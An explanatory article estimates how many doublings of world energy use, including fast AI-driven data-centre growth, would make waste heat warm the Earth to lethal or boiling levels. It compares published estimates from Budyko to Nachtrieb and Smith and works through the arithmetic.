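# How Long Until Growing Energy Use Overheats the Earth: Doubling Times from 2 Percent a Year to AI-Driven Industrial Growth

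## How does energy use warm the planet, and how does exponential growth work?

The energy people use eventually turns into waste heat. Every power station, car, furnace and computer gives some off, and the total warms the Earth directly, in addition to any warming from greenhouse gases. The effect is tiny today, but it grows in proportion to energy use, so it would not stay tiny for long if energy use kept doubling.

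In 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rates of his day, human heat would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. The physicists Balbi and Lingam quote him in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2025) and use the calculation to ask how long any technological species could keep growing on one planet. The question has lately become more practical because some forecasters think that an economy run by AI and robots could double its output in a year or less.

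### Where the energy goes

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Most of the energy in a car's petrol leaves the engine at once as heat, through the radiator and the exhaust. The rest moves the car, then turns to heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air the car stirs up. Light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. Computers move almost nothing, so practically all the energy that enters a data centre leaves as heat through the cooling system. Small exceptions include lamplight that escapes to space and energy that stays stored chemically in a refined metal, which is why Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calls waste heat the end product of "nearly all" energy use on Earth.

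People tend to misunderstand efficiency. An engine with efficiency η turns a quantity of energy E into useful work ηE and immediately gives off the rest, (1 − η)E, as heat. If the engine is driven by heat, η cannot exceed the Carnot limit, which is one minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and rejects it at 300 kelvin can therefore turn at most half of the heat into work. Real engines are less efficient than this limit allows. Balbi and Lingam estimate that half or more of the energy consumed worldwide is lost in conversion, and Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember, in a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), puts the loss at two-thirds of global supply.

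The other third also becomes heat, only a little later. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, began estimating this remainder in 2026. It calls it "useful energy", which van der Leun (2026), in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*, describes as the quantity that directly produces a service such as movement, heat or cooling. A train's motion turns into heat when it brakes, and a heated room loses its warmth through the windows. The whole energy supply is therefore the right measure of waste heat, and Balbi and Lingam accordingly treat the two as roughly equal. More efficient machines reduce this heat only if people get the same services from less energy. If people use the saved energy for more services, the planet receives as much heat as before.

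### How the Earth gets rid of heat

A hot pan cools mainly by warming the air around it. The Earth has no air around it to warm, only empty space, and so it can lose heat in just one way, by radiating it. At the temperatures found on Earth this radiation is infrared, invisible to the eye. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives its strength for an ideal radiator:

radiated power per square metre = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per kelvin to the fourth power. Because radiation depends on the fourth power of temperature, a body twice as hot in kelvin radiates sixteen times as much. A 1 percent rise in temperature, about 3 degrees for the Earth's surface, increases radiation by about 4 percent.

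The Earth is in energy balance when it radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs from the Sun plus whatever people release. A surface facing the Sun directly receives 1,360 W/m² of sunlight. The Earth intercepts sunlight over the area of a disc, but its spherical surface is four times as large, so the global average is 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and land reflect about 29 percent of that back to space (this fraction is the albedo), and the Earth absorbs the remaining sunlight, roughly 240 W/m².

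An ideal radiator that gives off 240 W/m² has a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The actual average at the surface is about 15 °C, or 288 kelvin, and the difference of 33 degrees is the natural greenhouse effect. A surface at 288 kelvin emits about 390 W/m², but the atmosphere absorbs much of this and returns part of it to the ground, so that only the equivalent of 240 W/m² gets out. Balbi and Lingam fold the whole of this into one equation:

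S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the incoming sunlight, A is the albedo, Q is the waste heat per square metre, and τ is the effective share of the surface's radiation that reaches space, about 0.62 for today's Earth.

If Q rises, more energy comes in than goes out, and the surplus warms the land, the air and above all the oceans. A warmer surface radiates more, so the warming continues until the outgoing radiation matches the incoming energy. The temperature at which that happens is the new equilibrium temperature, and reaching it takes time because the oceans heat slowly. Balbi and Lingam show that the final warming is proportional to Q as long as Q is small compared with the sunlight. With their numbers, the warming is about 0.3 degrees for every extra W/m².

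Balbi and Lingam tested this simple formula on a case that the climate scientist Mark Flanner had simulated in 2009 with a full climate model. In that case, the United States and western Europe release about 1.2 W/m² of heat by 2100. The formula gives a warming of 0.36 degrees, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 degrees for those regions. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, which is a little generous, since the formula's result is about a fifth to a third lower and it is a global formula applied to two regions. A shortfall is not surprising, because the formula holds the albedo and the atmosphere fixed, whereas real warming melts reflective ice and adds water vapour, a greenhouse gas, to the air. The formula therefore probably underestimates warming, but not by enough to change calculations about doubling much.

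### How much heat people release now

According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), the world's total energy supply was 655 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, up from 646 the year before. Averaged over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is 20.8 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts), or about 2,500 watts per person. Dividing this power by the Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres gives 0.041 W/m².

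Other counts differ somewhat. The Energy Institute reports only that supply passed 600 exajoules, Murphy used 18 TW, and Balbi and Lingam calculated 0.04 W/m² from figures for 2022. The total depends on how statisticians count each source. The IEA's method for nuclear power suits this calculation because it includes all the heat the reactors produce, not just the electricity. Reactors delivered 2,858 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 10 exajoules, but the IEA counts their supply as 31 exajoules. The other 20 or so exajoules went into rivers, seas and cooling towers, and they warm the Earth just as the electricity does. Much of the energy captured by solar and wind power would have become heat on Earth anyway, so 0.041 W/m² is if anything slightly too high as a figure for new heat.

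Either way, waste heat is tiny compared with the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which is nearly 6,000 times as strong. Even radioactive decay inside the planet supplies more heat, about 0.074 W/m² by the estimate that Balbi and Lingam cite. The most important comparison for the present climate is with greenhouse forcing, the extra heat that the atmosphere holds back because of the gases people have added to it. Balbi and Lingam put this at 2.7 W/m², about 66 times today's waste heat. By their formula, the waste heat from all the world's energy use warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. For the climate of the next few decades, it is negligible compared with carbon dioxide.

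Murphy makes the same point by comparing waste heat with the roughly 1 W/m² by which the Earth currently takes in more energy than it radiates, and he concludes that waste heat is about ten times smaller. The gap is actually wider, because his figure for waste heat, 0.1 W/m², divides the energy use of the year 2000 by the area of the Earth's disc, while the imbalance is an average over the whole surface. Averaged over that same surface, today's waste heat is about 25 times smaller than the imbalance.

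### What constant growth does

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage each year. The yearly additions then get larger and larger, because each year's percentage applies to a bigger total. The handiest way to describe such growth is by its doubling time, which stays the same however large the quantity has become. For a growth rate g compounded once a year,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln 2 = 0.693

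Some authors use a continuous rate r instead, as if the growth were added at every instant, and the doubling time is then 0.693/r. The two conventions hardly differ at a few percent a year. At 2.3 percent, the doubling time is 30.5 years with annual compounding and 30.1 years with continuous compounding. The difference is much larger at very high rates. At 100 percent, the doubling time is one year with annual compounding but 0.69 years, or a little over eight months, with continuous compounding.

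Murphy finds that world energy use typically grew 2 to 3 percent a year over the past century. He adopts 2.3 percent largely because it makes the arithmetic easy, since energy use then grows tenfold each century. His earlier essay *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) gives a longer record for the United States alone, with growth of 2.9 percent a year since 1650. The Energy Institute reports a sixfold rise in world demand over 75 years, which works out to 2.4 percent a year. Recent growth has been slower, at 1.3 percent in 2025 after a decade that averaged 1.4 percent, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

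| Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase in a century | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 53.7 years | 3.6 times | World, 2025 (IEA) |
| 2% | 35.0 years | 7.2 times | Low end of the historical range (Murphy) |
| 2.3% | 30.5 years | 9.7 times | Murphy's round figure |
| 2.4% | 29 years | 11 times | World, past 75 years (Energy Institute) |
| 2.9% | 24.2 years | 17 times | United States since 1650 (*Galactic-Scale Energy*) |
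| 3% | 23.4 years | 19 times | High end of the historical range (Murphy) |

A difference of one percentage point looks trivial in any single year. Over a century it separates a sevenfold increase from a nineteenfold one.

To find how long growth can go on before it reaches some given level, count the doublings in between and multiply by the time that each one takes:

N = log₂(threshold power / present power)

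time left = N × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times present power must double to reach the threshold. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

If the threshold were 1,000 times today's energy use, a figure invented for illustration, N would be 10.0, and at 2.3 percent growth a year the time left would be about 304 years. If the true threshold were ten times higher, at 10,000 times today's use, N would be 13.3 and the time left about 405 years. The tenfold mistake adds 3.3 doublings, because that many multiply energy use by about ten. A tenfold mistake about present power has the same effect, and so would a tenfold cut in the heat that each unit of energy gives off; Balbi and Lingam make this last point in defence of their own rough assumptions. An extra century matters, but it is a small change for an error that would ruin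 most calculations, and with a shorter doubling time the same 3.3 doublings would add far fewer years.

The time left is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. It is proportional to the doubling time, so halving the doubling time halves the time left. If the threshold is 1,000 times today's energy use, growth of 2 percent a year reaches it in 349 years, and growth of 3 percent reaches it in 234.

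Exponential growth also gives little warning, because nearly all of the absolute increase comes in the last few doublings. A quantity at 1 percent of its threshold is still 6.6 doublings away, but at half the threshold it is only one doubling away. A society that noticed the problem at the halfway mark would therefore have one doubling time to respond, which could be 30 years or a single year depending on the growth rate.

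The formula for the time left assumes a constant growth rate, but real growth never keeps to one rate for centuries. The number of doublings needed does not depend on the growth rate. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings whether they come evenly or in bursts, over three centuries or ten years.

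## How many doublings separate today's energy use from lethal heat?

By the simplest calculation, about ten doublings separate today's energy use from lethal heat. The thousandfold increase used above as an invented threshold is therefore close to a real one. An increase that large would warm the Earth by nearly 12 degrees, enough to make the open air deadly at the worst time of year in the places where most people now live. Melting ice and extra water vapour would amplify the warming, so lethal heat would arrive about one and a half doublings sooner.

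### From waste heat to warming

A little algebra turns Balbi and Lingam's energy balance into a formula for temperature. Without waste heat, the surface has a temperature T₀ of 288 kelvin, and the Earth radiates the 240 W/m² that it absorbs from the Sun:

240 = τσT₀⁴

If people then release waste heat Q, in W/m², the surface warms to a new temperature T:

240 + Q = τσT⁴

Dividing one equation by the other cancels τ and σ and leaves

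T = T₀ × (1 + Q/240)^(1/4)

Because the share of the surface's radiation that gets through the atmosphere cancels out, we don't need to know it. This is valid only if the share stays constant as the planet warms. It doesn't, and we correct for that below.

To find how much heat produces a given warming, solve the formula for Q:

Q = 240 × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1]

A warming of 12 degrees takes the surface from 288 to 300 kelvin. The steps are then:

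T/T₀ = 300/288 = 1.0417

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1.177

Q = 240 × 0.177 = 42.6 W/m²

total power = 42.6 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 21,700 TW

multiple of today's energy use = 21,700/20.8 = 1,040

doublings = log₂ 1,040 = 10.0

Most of this warming would come in the last few doublings. After seven more doublings of energy use, the formula gives 1.6 degrees of warming. The eighth doubling raises it to 3.1 degrees, the ninth to 6.1 and the tenth to 11.8.

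### Which temperature to count to

The number of doublings depends on which temperature is treated as the limit, and papers choose different ones. *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* (Strona and Bradshaw, 2018) simulates a collapse of biodiversity at 5 to 6 degrees of warming. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) calculates that 11 to 12 degrees would bring intolerable heat to the regions where most people live. Balbi and Lingam think 12 degrees may be too high a limit and count doublings to about 6. They also count to the moist greenhouse, a much hotter state near 330 kelvin in which a planet can lose much of its water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) counts to the boiling point of water.

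| Threshold | Surface temperature | Waste heat | World energy use | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees warmer: collapse of biodiversity | 294 K (21 °C) | 21 W/m² | 10,500 TW | 510 | 9.0 |
| 12 degrees warmer: lethal heat stress for most of today's population | 300 K (27 °C) | 43 W/m² | 21,700 TW | 1,040 | 10.0 |
| Moist greenhouse | 330 K (57 °C) | 174 W/m² | 88,600 TW | 4,260 | 12.1 |
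| Boiling point of water | 373 K (100 °C) | 435 W/m² | 222,000 TW | 10,700 | 13.4 |

Reaching the boiling point would take 21 times as much energy use as reaching 6 degrees of warming, but that is only 4.4 more doublings. Heat would kill people long before the boiling point, so boiling is the wrong marker for human survival. Using it instead of the 12-degree threshold adds just 3.4 doublings, which would take about a century at historical growth rates, or a little more than three years if energy use doubled every year.

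### What kills at 12 degrees

The danger of a 27 °C average comes from the hottest and most humid days, since plenty of people live in places that are about that warm all year.

A resting human body produces about 100 watts of heat and must get rid of all of it. In hot weather it relies on sweat, which cools the skin by evaporating. Humid air slows evaporation, so air temperature alone is a poor measure of the danger. A better measure is the wet-bulb temperature, which is read from a well-ventilated thermometer with its bulb wrapped in wet cloth. This is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in that air. It is far below the air temperature in dry air and equal to it in saturated air.

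The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin must be cooler, at 35 °C or less, for heat to flow outwards. Once the wet-bulb temperature passes 35 °C, evaporation can no longer keep the skin that cool, and heat builds up inside the body. Sherwood and Huber put the lethal core temperature at 42 to 43 °C and estimate that people could endure wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C for a few hours at most. Their limit is generous because it assumes a person who is naked, soaked with water, out of the sun, in a gale and doing no work.

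No place on Earth came near a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C in the 1999 to 2008 weather data that Sherwood and Huber examined. The wet-bulb temperature never went above 31 °C, and its yearly maximum at any given place was most commonly 26 or 27 °C. The hottest deserts are too dry to reach higher wet-bulb temperatures than the humid tropics. Hot, humid air becomes buoyant and sets off storms that cool the surface.

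Global warming would raise these maxima. In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, they rose by 0.75 degrees for each degree of average warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. At that rate, raising the wet-bulb temperature in today's worst places by the 5 or so degrees needed to pass 35 °C would take about 7 degrees of global warming. The most common yearly maximum would have to rise by 8.5 degrees, which would take 11 or 12 degrees of global warming. In a simulation of roughly that much warming, even Siberia had humid heat worse than anything in today's tropics. Newer and more detailed climate models reach 35 °C with less warming in the worst-affected regions. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites several that do so around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia with only 3 to 4 degrees of global warming.

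Sherwood and Huber derived the 35 °C wet-bulb limit from physics, without testing it on anyone. Researchers at Penn State University later tested it in *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022). Their volunteers did light activity, comparable to everyday tasks, in steadily hotter or more humid air until their bodies could no longer hold a stable temperature. That happened well below 35 °C in every case. The average limit was 30.6 °C in humid air. In hot, dry air it was only 25 to 28 °C, Penn State reports, because the body gained heat from the air faster than sweat could remove it.

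Researchers use this kind of test to find the point at which core temperature begins to climb, and they assume it would keep climbing. Robert Meade and colleagues checked that assumption with 12 volunteers, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. The volunteers came back for a nine-hour session at 42 °C and 57 percent humidity, just above their estimated limits. Their core temperatures kept rising, and many could not finish.

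A rising core temperature takes time to kill, so Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, defined death as reaching a core temperature of 43 °C within six hours. For young adults resting in the shade, they put the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 34.1 °C in very humid air and 25.8 °C in very dry air. For people over 65, the limits were 33.7 and 21.9 °C. Sherwood and Huber were nearly right about humid heat but much too optimistic about dry heat, where the body cannot produce sweat fast enough.

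Records of heatwaves support the lower limits. The Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) describes how Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied a model of this type to six heatwaves between 2003 and 2024. All six passed the survival limit for older people in direct sun, although none reached a wet-bulb temperature of 31 °C. In a catalogue of deadly heatwaves examined in *Reclassifying lethal heat*, more than half stayed below a wet-bulb temperature of 25 °C, and none exceeded 35 °C.

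By contrast, the recent paper *HomoTherm* compares four models of the human body, three of which put the survival limit above 37 °C when sweating is unrestricted. In the HomoTherm model, skin can get hotter than 35 °C, so it can still lose heat to air at 36 °C. People cannot survive much hotter skin, though, since Sherwood and Huber cite evidence that a skin temperature of 37 to 38 °C goes with a lethal core temperature. Even if the true limit were 37 °C, the threshold would move from 12 to nearly 15 degrees of global warming, a difference of about a third of a doubling.

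The lower limits make a bigger difference. If people cannot tolerate a wet-bulb temperature of 31 °C for long, then by Sherwood and Huber's ratio the most common yearly maximum reaches that limit after about 6 degrees of global warming, one doubling before the 12-degree threshold. That limit would apply to ordinary activity, and healthy people resting in the shade could survive somewhat higher temperatures.

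Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could save most of humanity, chiefly because billions of people could not afford the power. That would not be a problem in a world with a thousand times today's energy supply, where cooling every home would take a tiny part of the total. Their other objections would still apply: air conditioning does nothing for the biosphere or for people who work outside, it would keep people indoors for long periods, and any power failure could kill. Twelve degrees of warming is therefore a lethal threshold for people who depend on the outdoors, though a rich society living in cooled buildings might survive it if it could also grow its food indoors.

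### Could 6 degrees be enough?

Strona and Bradshaw studied the ecosystems that supply people's food. They built 2,000 simplified virtual Earths, filled them with species arranged in food webs, and gave each species a tolerable temperature range based on data from real plants and animals. They then warmed half of these worlds and cooled the rest, a hundredth of a degree at a time. In one version of the simulation, a species died out only when the temperature went outside its range. In the other, an animal species could also die out from losing too much of its food.

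The food webs multiplied the direct effect of the temperature change by up to ten. Diversity collapsed at around 5 degrees of warming, and even species that could stand extreme heat disappeared. Plants failed at lower temperatures than animals did, which left the animals without food. Strona and Bradshaw compare the result with the end-Permian extinction, which nearly wiped out life on Earth and coincided with a warming of about 6 degrees.

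This threshold is less certain than the one for heat stress. Strona and Bradshaw inferred each plant's upper limit from the places where it grows now, and many plants can probably survive more heat than they experience there. The simulations also left out the oceans. *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change*, which later modeled land vertebrates, found a far smaller effect, with lost food links and similar interactions adding 18 to 34 percent to the losses by 2100. That model may underestimate the effect, because its supply of plants and insects never runs out.

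The fossil record also shows that a hot Earth can be full of life. In the Paleogene, which began 66 million years ago, the planet was at times perhaps 10 degrees warmer than now, and Sherwood and Huber note that mammals survived. But those species had far longer to adapt. Strona and Bradshaw assume warming too fast for new species to evolve, and waste heat that doubled every few decades, let alone every year, would warm the planet that fast.

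Whichever threshold is right, the count changes by only one doubling, from 10.0 to 9.0.

### Water vapour and ice bring the threshold closer

The simple formula implies that the Earth radiates an extra 3.3 W/m² for each degree the surface warms (4 × 240/288). The real planet sheds less extra heat per degree, because warming also adds water vapour to the air and melts reflective ice. Climate scientists call these effects feedbacks and include them in the feedback parameter, which is the extra heat the Earth sheds per degree of warming. The smaller this parameter is, the more the planet must warm to shed a given amount of heat.

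Estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide give a value for the feedback parameter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air holds back about 3.9 W/m² of heat. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considers it likely that such a doubling would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) gets about 3 degrees from theory, without relying on simulated warming. Dividing 3.9 by 3 gives 1.3 W/m² per degree, and a slightly more sensitive climate would give 1.2.

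With a value of 1.25 W/m² per degree, 12 degrees of warming requires 15 W/m² of waste heat, compared with 42.6 under the simple formula. That is 7,650 TW, or about 370 times today's energy use, which lowers the number of doublings from 10.0 to 8.5. For 6 degrees, the number falls from 9.0 to 7.5. The panel's likely range for carbon dioxide gives 8.2 to 8.8 doublings for the 12-degree threshold, so the remaining uncertainty about feedbacks changes the number by less than one doubling.

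This correction is uncertain because it assumes that waste heat warms the planet as much per watt as carbon dioxide does, and that a response estimated for about 3 degrees of warming still holds at 12. According to *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback* (2026), the feedback parameter already shifts from decade to decade with the pattern of sea temperatures, and it has recently moved towards a less stable climate. Even so, 8.5 is a better estimate than 10.0, because the formula leaves out effects that certainly exist and together increase the warming.

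Flanner's climate simulations gave more warming than the formula, which is consistent with this but cannot be used to measure it. The difference is only 0.3 to 0.6 of a doubling, but it applies to two regions, and winds carry much of the heat released there to the rest of the planet.

A feedback parameter of 1.25 is unsuitable for the two hottest thresholds. At 100 °C, steam would make up a large part of the atmosphere, and the share of radiation that escapes to space could not stay at today's 0.62. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their formula underestimates warming for this reason, so the 12.1 doublings to a moist greenhouse and the 13.4 to boiling are best read as upper limits.

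Greenhouse gases could also use up part of the 12-degree margin. If they had already warmed the planet by 3 degrees, waste heat would have to supply only the other 9. That would take 31 W/m² by the simple formula, which brings the threshold less than half a doubling closer.

### Starting from 255 or 288 kelvin

Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate for boiling works out to 14.4 doublings, one more than the 13.4 in the table. They give it as a natural logarithm, 10.0, which converts to doublings when divided by 0.693. Their figure for present energy use, 633 exajoules a year, is too close to the IEA's 655 to explain the gap.

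The explanation is the starting temperature. Their result matches a start at 255 kelvin, the temperature of an ideal radiator that gives off 240 W/m². The formula then requires

Q = 240 × [(373/255)⁴ − 1] = 859 W/m²

which is nearly twice the 435 W/m² needed from a start at 288 kelvin, and a factor of two is one doubling.

The better starting temperature is 288 kelvin, because people, crops and oceans are at the surface. Starting at 255 calculates the heat needed to boil a planet with no greenhouse effect. The error hardly matters for the thresholds that concern people. Warming of 12 degrees takes 48 W/m² from 255 kelvin and 43 from 288, a difference of a fifth of a doubling.

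### If only AI's energy use doubles

All these counts start from the 20.8 TW that the whole world uses, which is the right baseline if total energy use doubles. If only AI's energy use grows fast, that growth starts from a far smaller base.

Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of world electricity at 1.5 percent in 2024 and its recent growth at 15 percent a year. These figures come from a chart that covers all data centres, including the many that do work other than AI. World electricity use averages a little over 3 TW, so 1.5 percent of it is about 50 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts). At 15 percent growth a year, that would reach about 66 GW in 2026.

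For AI to use as much energy as the whole world does now, data centre power would have to double 8.3 times, from 66 GW to 20.8 TW, or 8.7 times from its 2024 level. Even then, the heat would barely warm the planet. Reaching the 12-degree threshold would take another ten doublings, or 8.5 with feedbacks, for a total of 17 to 19 from today's data centres.

These starting figures are rough. Power stations that burn fuel or split uranium release at least as much heat as they deliver in electricity, and counting that heat as AI's could lower the number of doublings by about one. If AI used only a quarter of the power in data centres, the number would rise by two.

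Nachtrieb and Smith's worked example skips these early doublings. It applies the 15 percent growth rate of data centres to the whole world's energy use from the first year, so it reaches boiling in 67 years. Starting from AI's actual share would add about 40 years. Their computer simulation handles this better because AI's demand grows at 15 percent in it and all other demand grows at 2 percent.

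The choice of starting point thus changes the count by eight or nine doublings, while the choice between 6 and 12 degrees changes it by one and the feedbacks change it by one and a half. A forecast of very fast growth depends heavily on whether the whole economy is assumed to speed up or only a small new part is assumed to outgrow the rest.

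## How long would it take at the historical 2 to 3 percent a year?

At 2 to 3 percent a year, world energy use would reach the 12-degree threshold in roughly 200 to 350 years. The time is shortest with 3 percent growth and the water vapour and ice feedbacks included, and longest with 2 percent growth and no feedbacks. Scientists have published similar calculations since the 1960s, with answers ranging from 82 to 1,000 years. The physics is nearly the same in all of them, and the answers vary mainly because the calculations use very different growth rates, limits and starting years.

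### Two calculations from years of very fast growth

Budyko's estimate of less than two hundred years is the oldest of these. It appears in *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth* (1969), in a short passage on human heat that repeats a calculation he first made in 1961. The paper is mainly about ice ages, and in it Budyko calculated that a 1.6 percent loss of sunlight would let ice spread to the equator. He directed the Main Geophysical Observatory in Leningrad from 1954 to 1972 (Oldfield, *Mikhail Budyko's (1920–2001) contributions to Global Climate Science*, 2016).

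The passage gives no growth rate, but its 200-year timeline implies about 5 percent a year. The world used about 6.6 TW in the early 1970s, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, so energy use would have to double 14.2 times to match that, or about once every 14 years. By the simple formula, the Earth's surface would then average about 70 °C. Warming would have reached the 12-degree threshold about 35 years earlier.

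Budyko's estimate of how strongly the planet responds to heat was also more realistic than the simple formula's. Using radiation data for 260 weather stations, he found that 1 percent more sunlight would warm the Earth by 1.5 degrees. That is about 1.5 W/m² per degree, close to the modern value of 1.25 with feedbacks. With Budyko's value, the 12-degree threshold is 8.8 doublings away from today's energy use.

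The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner chose a much stricter limit in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975). He thought that even 1 degree of warming would severely change sea level, cloud and rainfall. One degree is about 0.3 percent of the Earth's absolute temperature, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so he capped human energy release at 1.2 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. That is 2,100 TW, or 317 times the 6.6 TW in use at the time. At 7 percent growth a year, the world would reach that limit in 82 years, around 2054.

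His limit is slightly too high, because he took 1.2 percent of all arriving sunlight, including what the Earth reflects. Using the simple formula's figure of 1,700 TW for 1 degree of warming moves the date by only three years at 7 percent growth.

The growth rate was a much bigger mistake. Von Hoerner applied the 7 percent growth in Western energy consumption to the whole world. At that rate the world would now be using about 270 TW, 13 times the actual 20.8 TW. Actual growth from his starting figure of 6.6 TW averaged about 2.2 percent a year.

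He wrote at the end of a period of exceptionally fast growth. According to the Energy Institute, world oil consumption grew 7.8 percent a year before 1973, then 2.2 percent a year between the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. If the earlier pace had continued, the world would have burned as much oil in the mid-1980s as it did in 2025.

### Slower growth moves the date back

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to the question in a July 2008 article for the geophysics newspaper *Eos*. He had started thinking about waste heat during a seminar on climate change the year before, according to a *Boston Globe* article that Common Dreams (2009) reprinted. According to the blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008), Chaisson assumed that energy use grows with the economy and that a healthy economy grows by at least about 1 percent a year.

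Later summaries of Chaisson's estimate differ. Common Dreams reports at least 3 degrees of warming in roughly 300 years, while Balbi and Lingam report about 10 degrees in 350. Both fit the same growth curve. If world energy use grows 2 percent a year from its 2008 level of about 16 TW, the simple formula gives 3 degrees of warming after 290 years and 10 degrees after 355, less than two doublings later.

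Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, redid von Hoerner's calculation with four more decades of data. They fitted a growth rate of 2.6 percent a year to world energy use from 1850 to 2015, and 2.0 percent to the years since 1975. They also replaced von Hoerner's warming limit of 1 degree with Sherwood and Huber's 12 degrees. Reaching the higher limit would take energy use of 22,000 TW, which the world would reach in 2290 at 2.6 percent growth or in 2370 at 2 percent.

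They also chose 10,000 TW as a round figure for the level at which waste heat would first matter to the climate as a whole. At 2.6 percent growth a year, the world would pass that level in 2260, only 30 years before it reaches the 12-degree threshold.

### Murphy's four centuries

Murphy has published the calculation twice. His 2011 essay *Galactic-Scale Energy* starts from 12 TW, and his 2022 comment in *Nature Physics* starts from 18 TW. Both use his round figure of 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold growth per century, so the time left in years is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which energy use grows.

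Murphy counts to the boiling point of water. He works out the temperature at which a planet with no greenhouse effect would radiate away the sunlight and the waste heat, then adds a fixed 33 degrees for greenhouse gases. For the surface to reach 373 kelvin, the radiating temperature must therefore be 340 kelvin. He divides all the heat by the area of the Earth's disc, a quarter of its surface area, so the Stefan–Boltzmann law gains a factor of four:

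radiation at 340 K = 4σ × 340⁴ = 3,031 W/m²

absorbed sunlight = 1,360 × (1 − 0.293) = 961 W/m²

waste heat needed = 3,031 − 961 = 2,070 W/m²

total power = 2,070 W/m² × 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m² = 264,000 TW

multiple of 18 TW = 14,700

time left = 100 × log₁₀ 14,700 = 417 years

This is his figure of "just over 400 years". Fixing the greenhouse effect at 33 degrees makes little difference. Under the simple formula, in which the greenhouse effect grows in proportion to the temperature, boiling comes at 222,000 TW, only eight years earlier.

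For the 12-degree threshold, the same steps give

21,700 TW / 18 TW = 1,206

time left = 100 × log₁₀ 1,206 = 308 years

or about 263 years with feedbacks. Either way, that is more than a century before Murphy's boiling point.

Murphy's path reaches about 100 TW in 2100, 1,000 TW in 2200 and 10,000 TW around 2300. The simple formula gives warming of 0.06, 0.6 and 5.7 degrees for those amounts, and 46 degrees a century later. Around 2150, waste heat would average 0.68 watts per square metre across the planet. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page by the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, gives the same figure for western Europe in Flanner's 2009 data.

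### A clock that starts in 1800

Balbi and Lingam find that at growth of about 1 percent a year, a planet like the Earth loses habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. This looks like the longest estimate, but they count from the start of exponential growth, which they put at about 1800 for humans. At that time the world used about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.7 TW.

At 1 percent growth a year, 6 degrees of warming would take about 970 years from that start and about 625 years from today's 20.8 TW. The difference of 345 years is how long energy use would have taken to climb from 0.7 to 20.8 TW at that rate. The climb actually took about 225 years, roughly 120 fewer.

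Balbi and Lingam also tried to give a technological species as much time as possible. They placed its planet at the cold outer edge of the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which liquid water can last on the surface. They calculated how long waste heat would take to make it as hot as a planet at the inner edge. For every type of star they considered, this took less than 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 percent or more a year.

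Nachtrieb and Smith also get 1,000 years at 1 percent growth, counting from today to the boiling point, and 333 years at 3 percent. They call 1 percent the historical industrial rate, but their own figure for growth in world energy use between 1964 and 2024 is 2.14 percent a year. At that rate, their formula gives 467 years.

### Why the published answers differ

The last column of this table uses the simple formula to show how many years after 2025 warming would reach 12 degrees. Every calculation in this column has the same start and limit, so only the growth rate differs.

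| Calculation | Growth per year | Limit chosen | Published answer | Years from 2025 to 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budyko | About 5% (implied) | Waste heat rivals sunlight | Under 200 years | 140 |
| von Hoerner | 7% | 1 degree | 82 years | 105 |
| Chaisson | About 2% (implied) | 3 or 10 degrees | About 300 or 350 years | 350 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 2.6% or 2% | 12 degrees | The year 2290 or 2370 | 270 or 350 |
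| Murphy | 2.3% | Boiling | Just over 400 years | 305 |
| Balbi and Lingam | 1% | 6 degrees or more | Roughly 1,000 years, counted from about 1800 | 700 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 1% or 3% | Boiling | 1,000 or 333 years | 700 or 235 |

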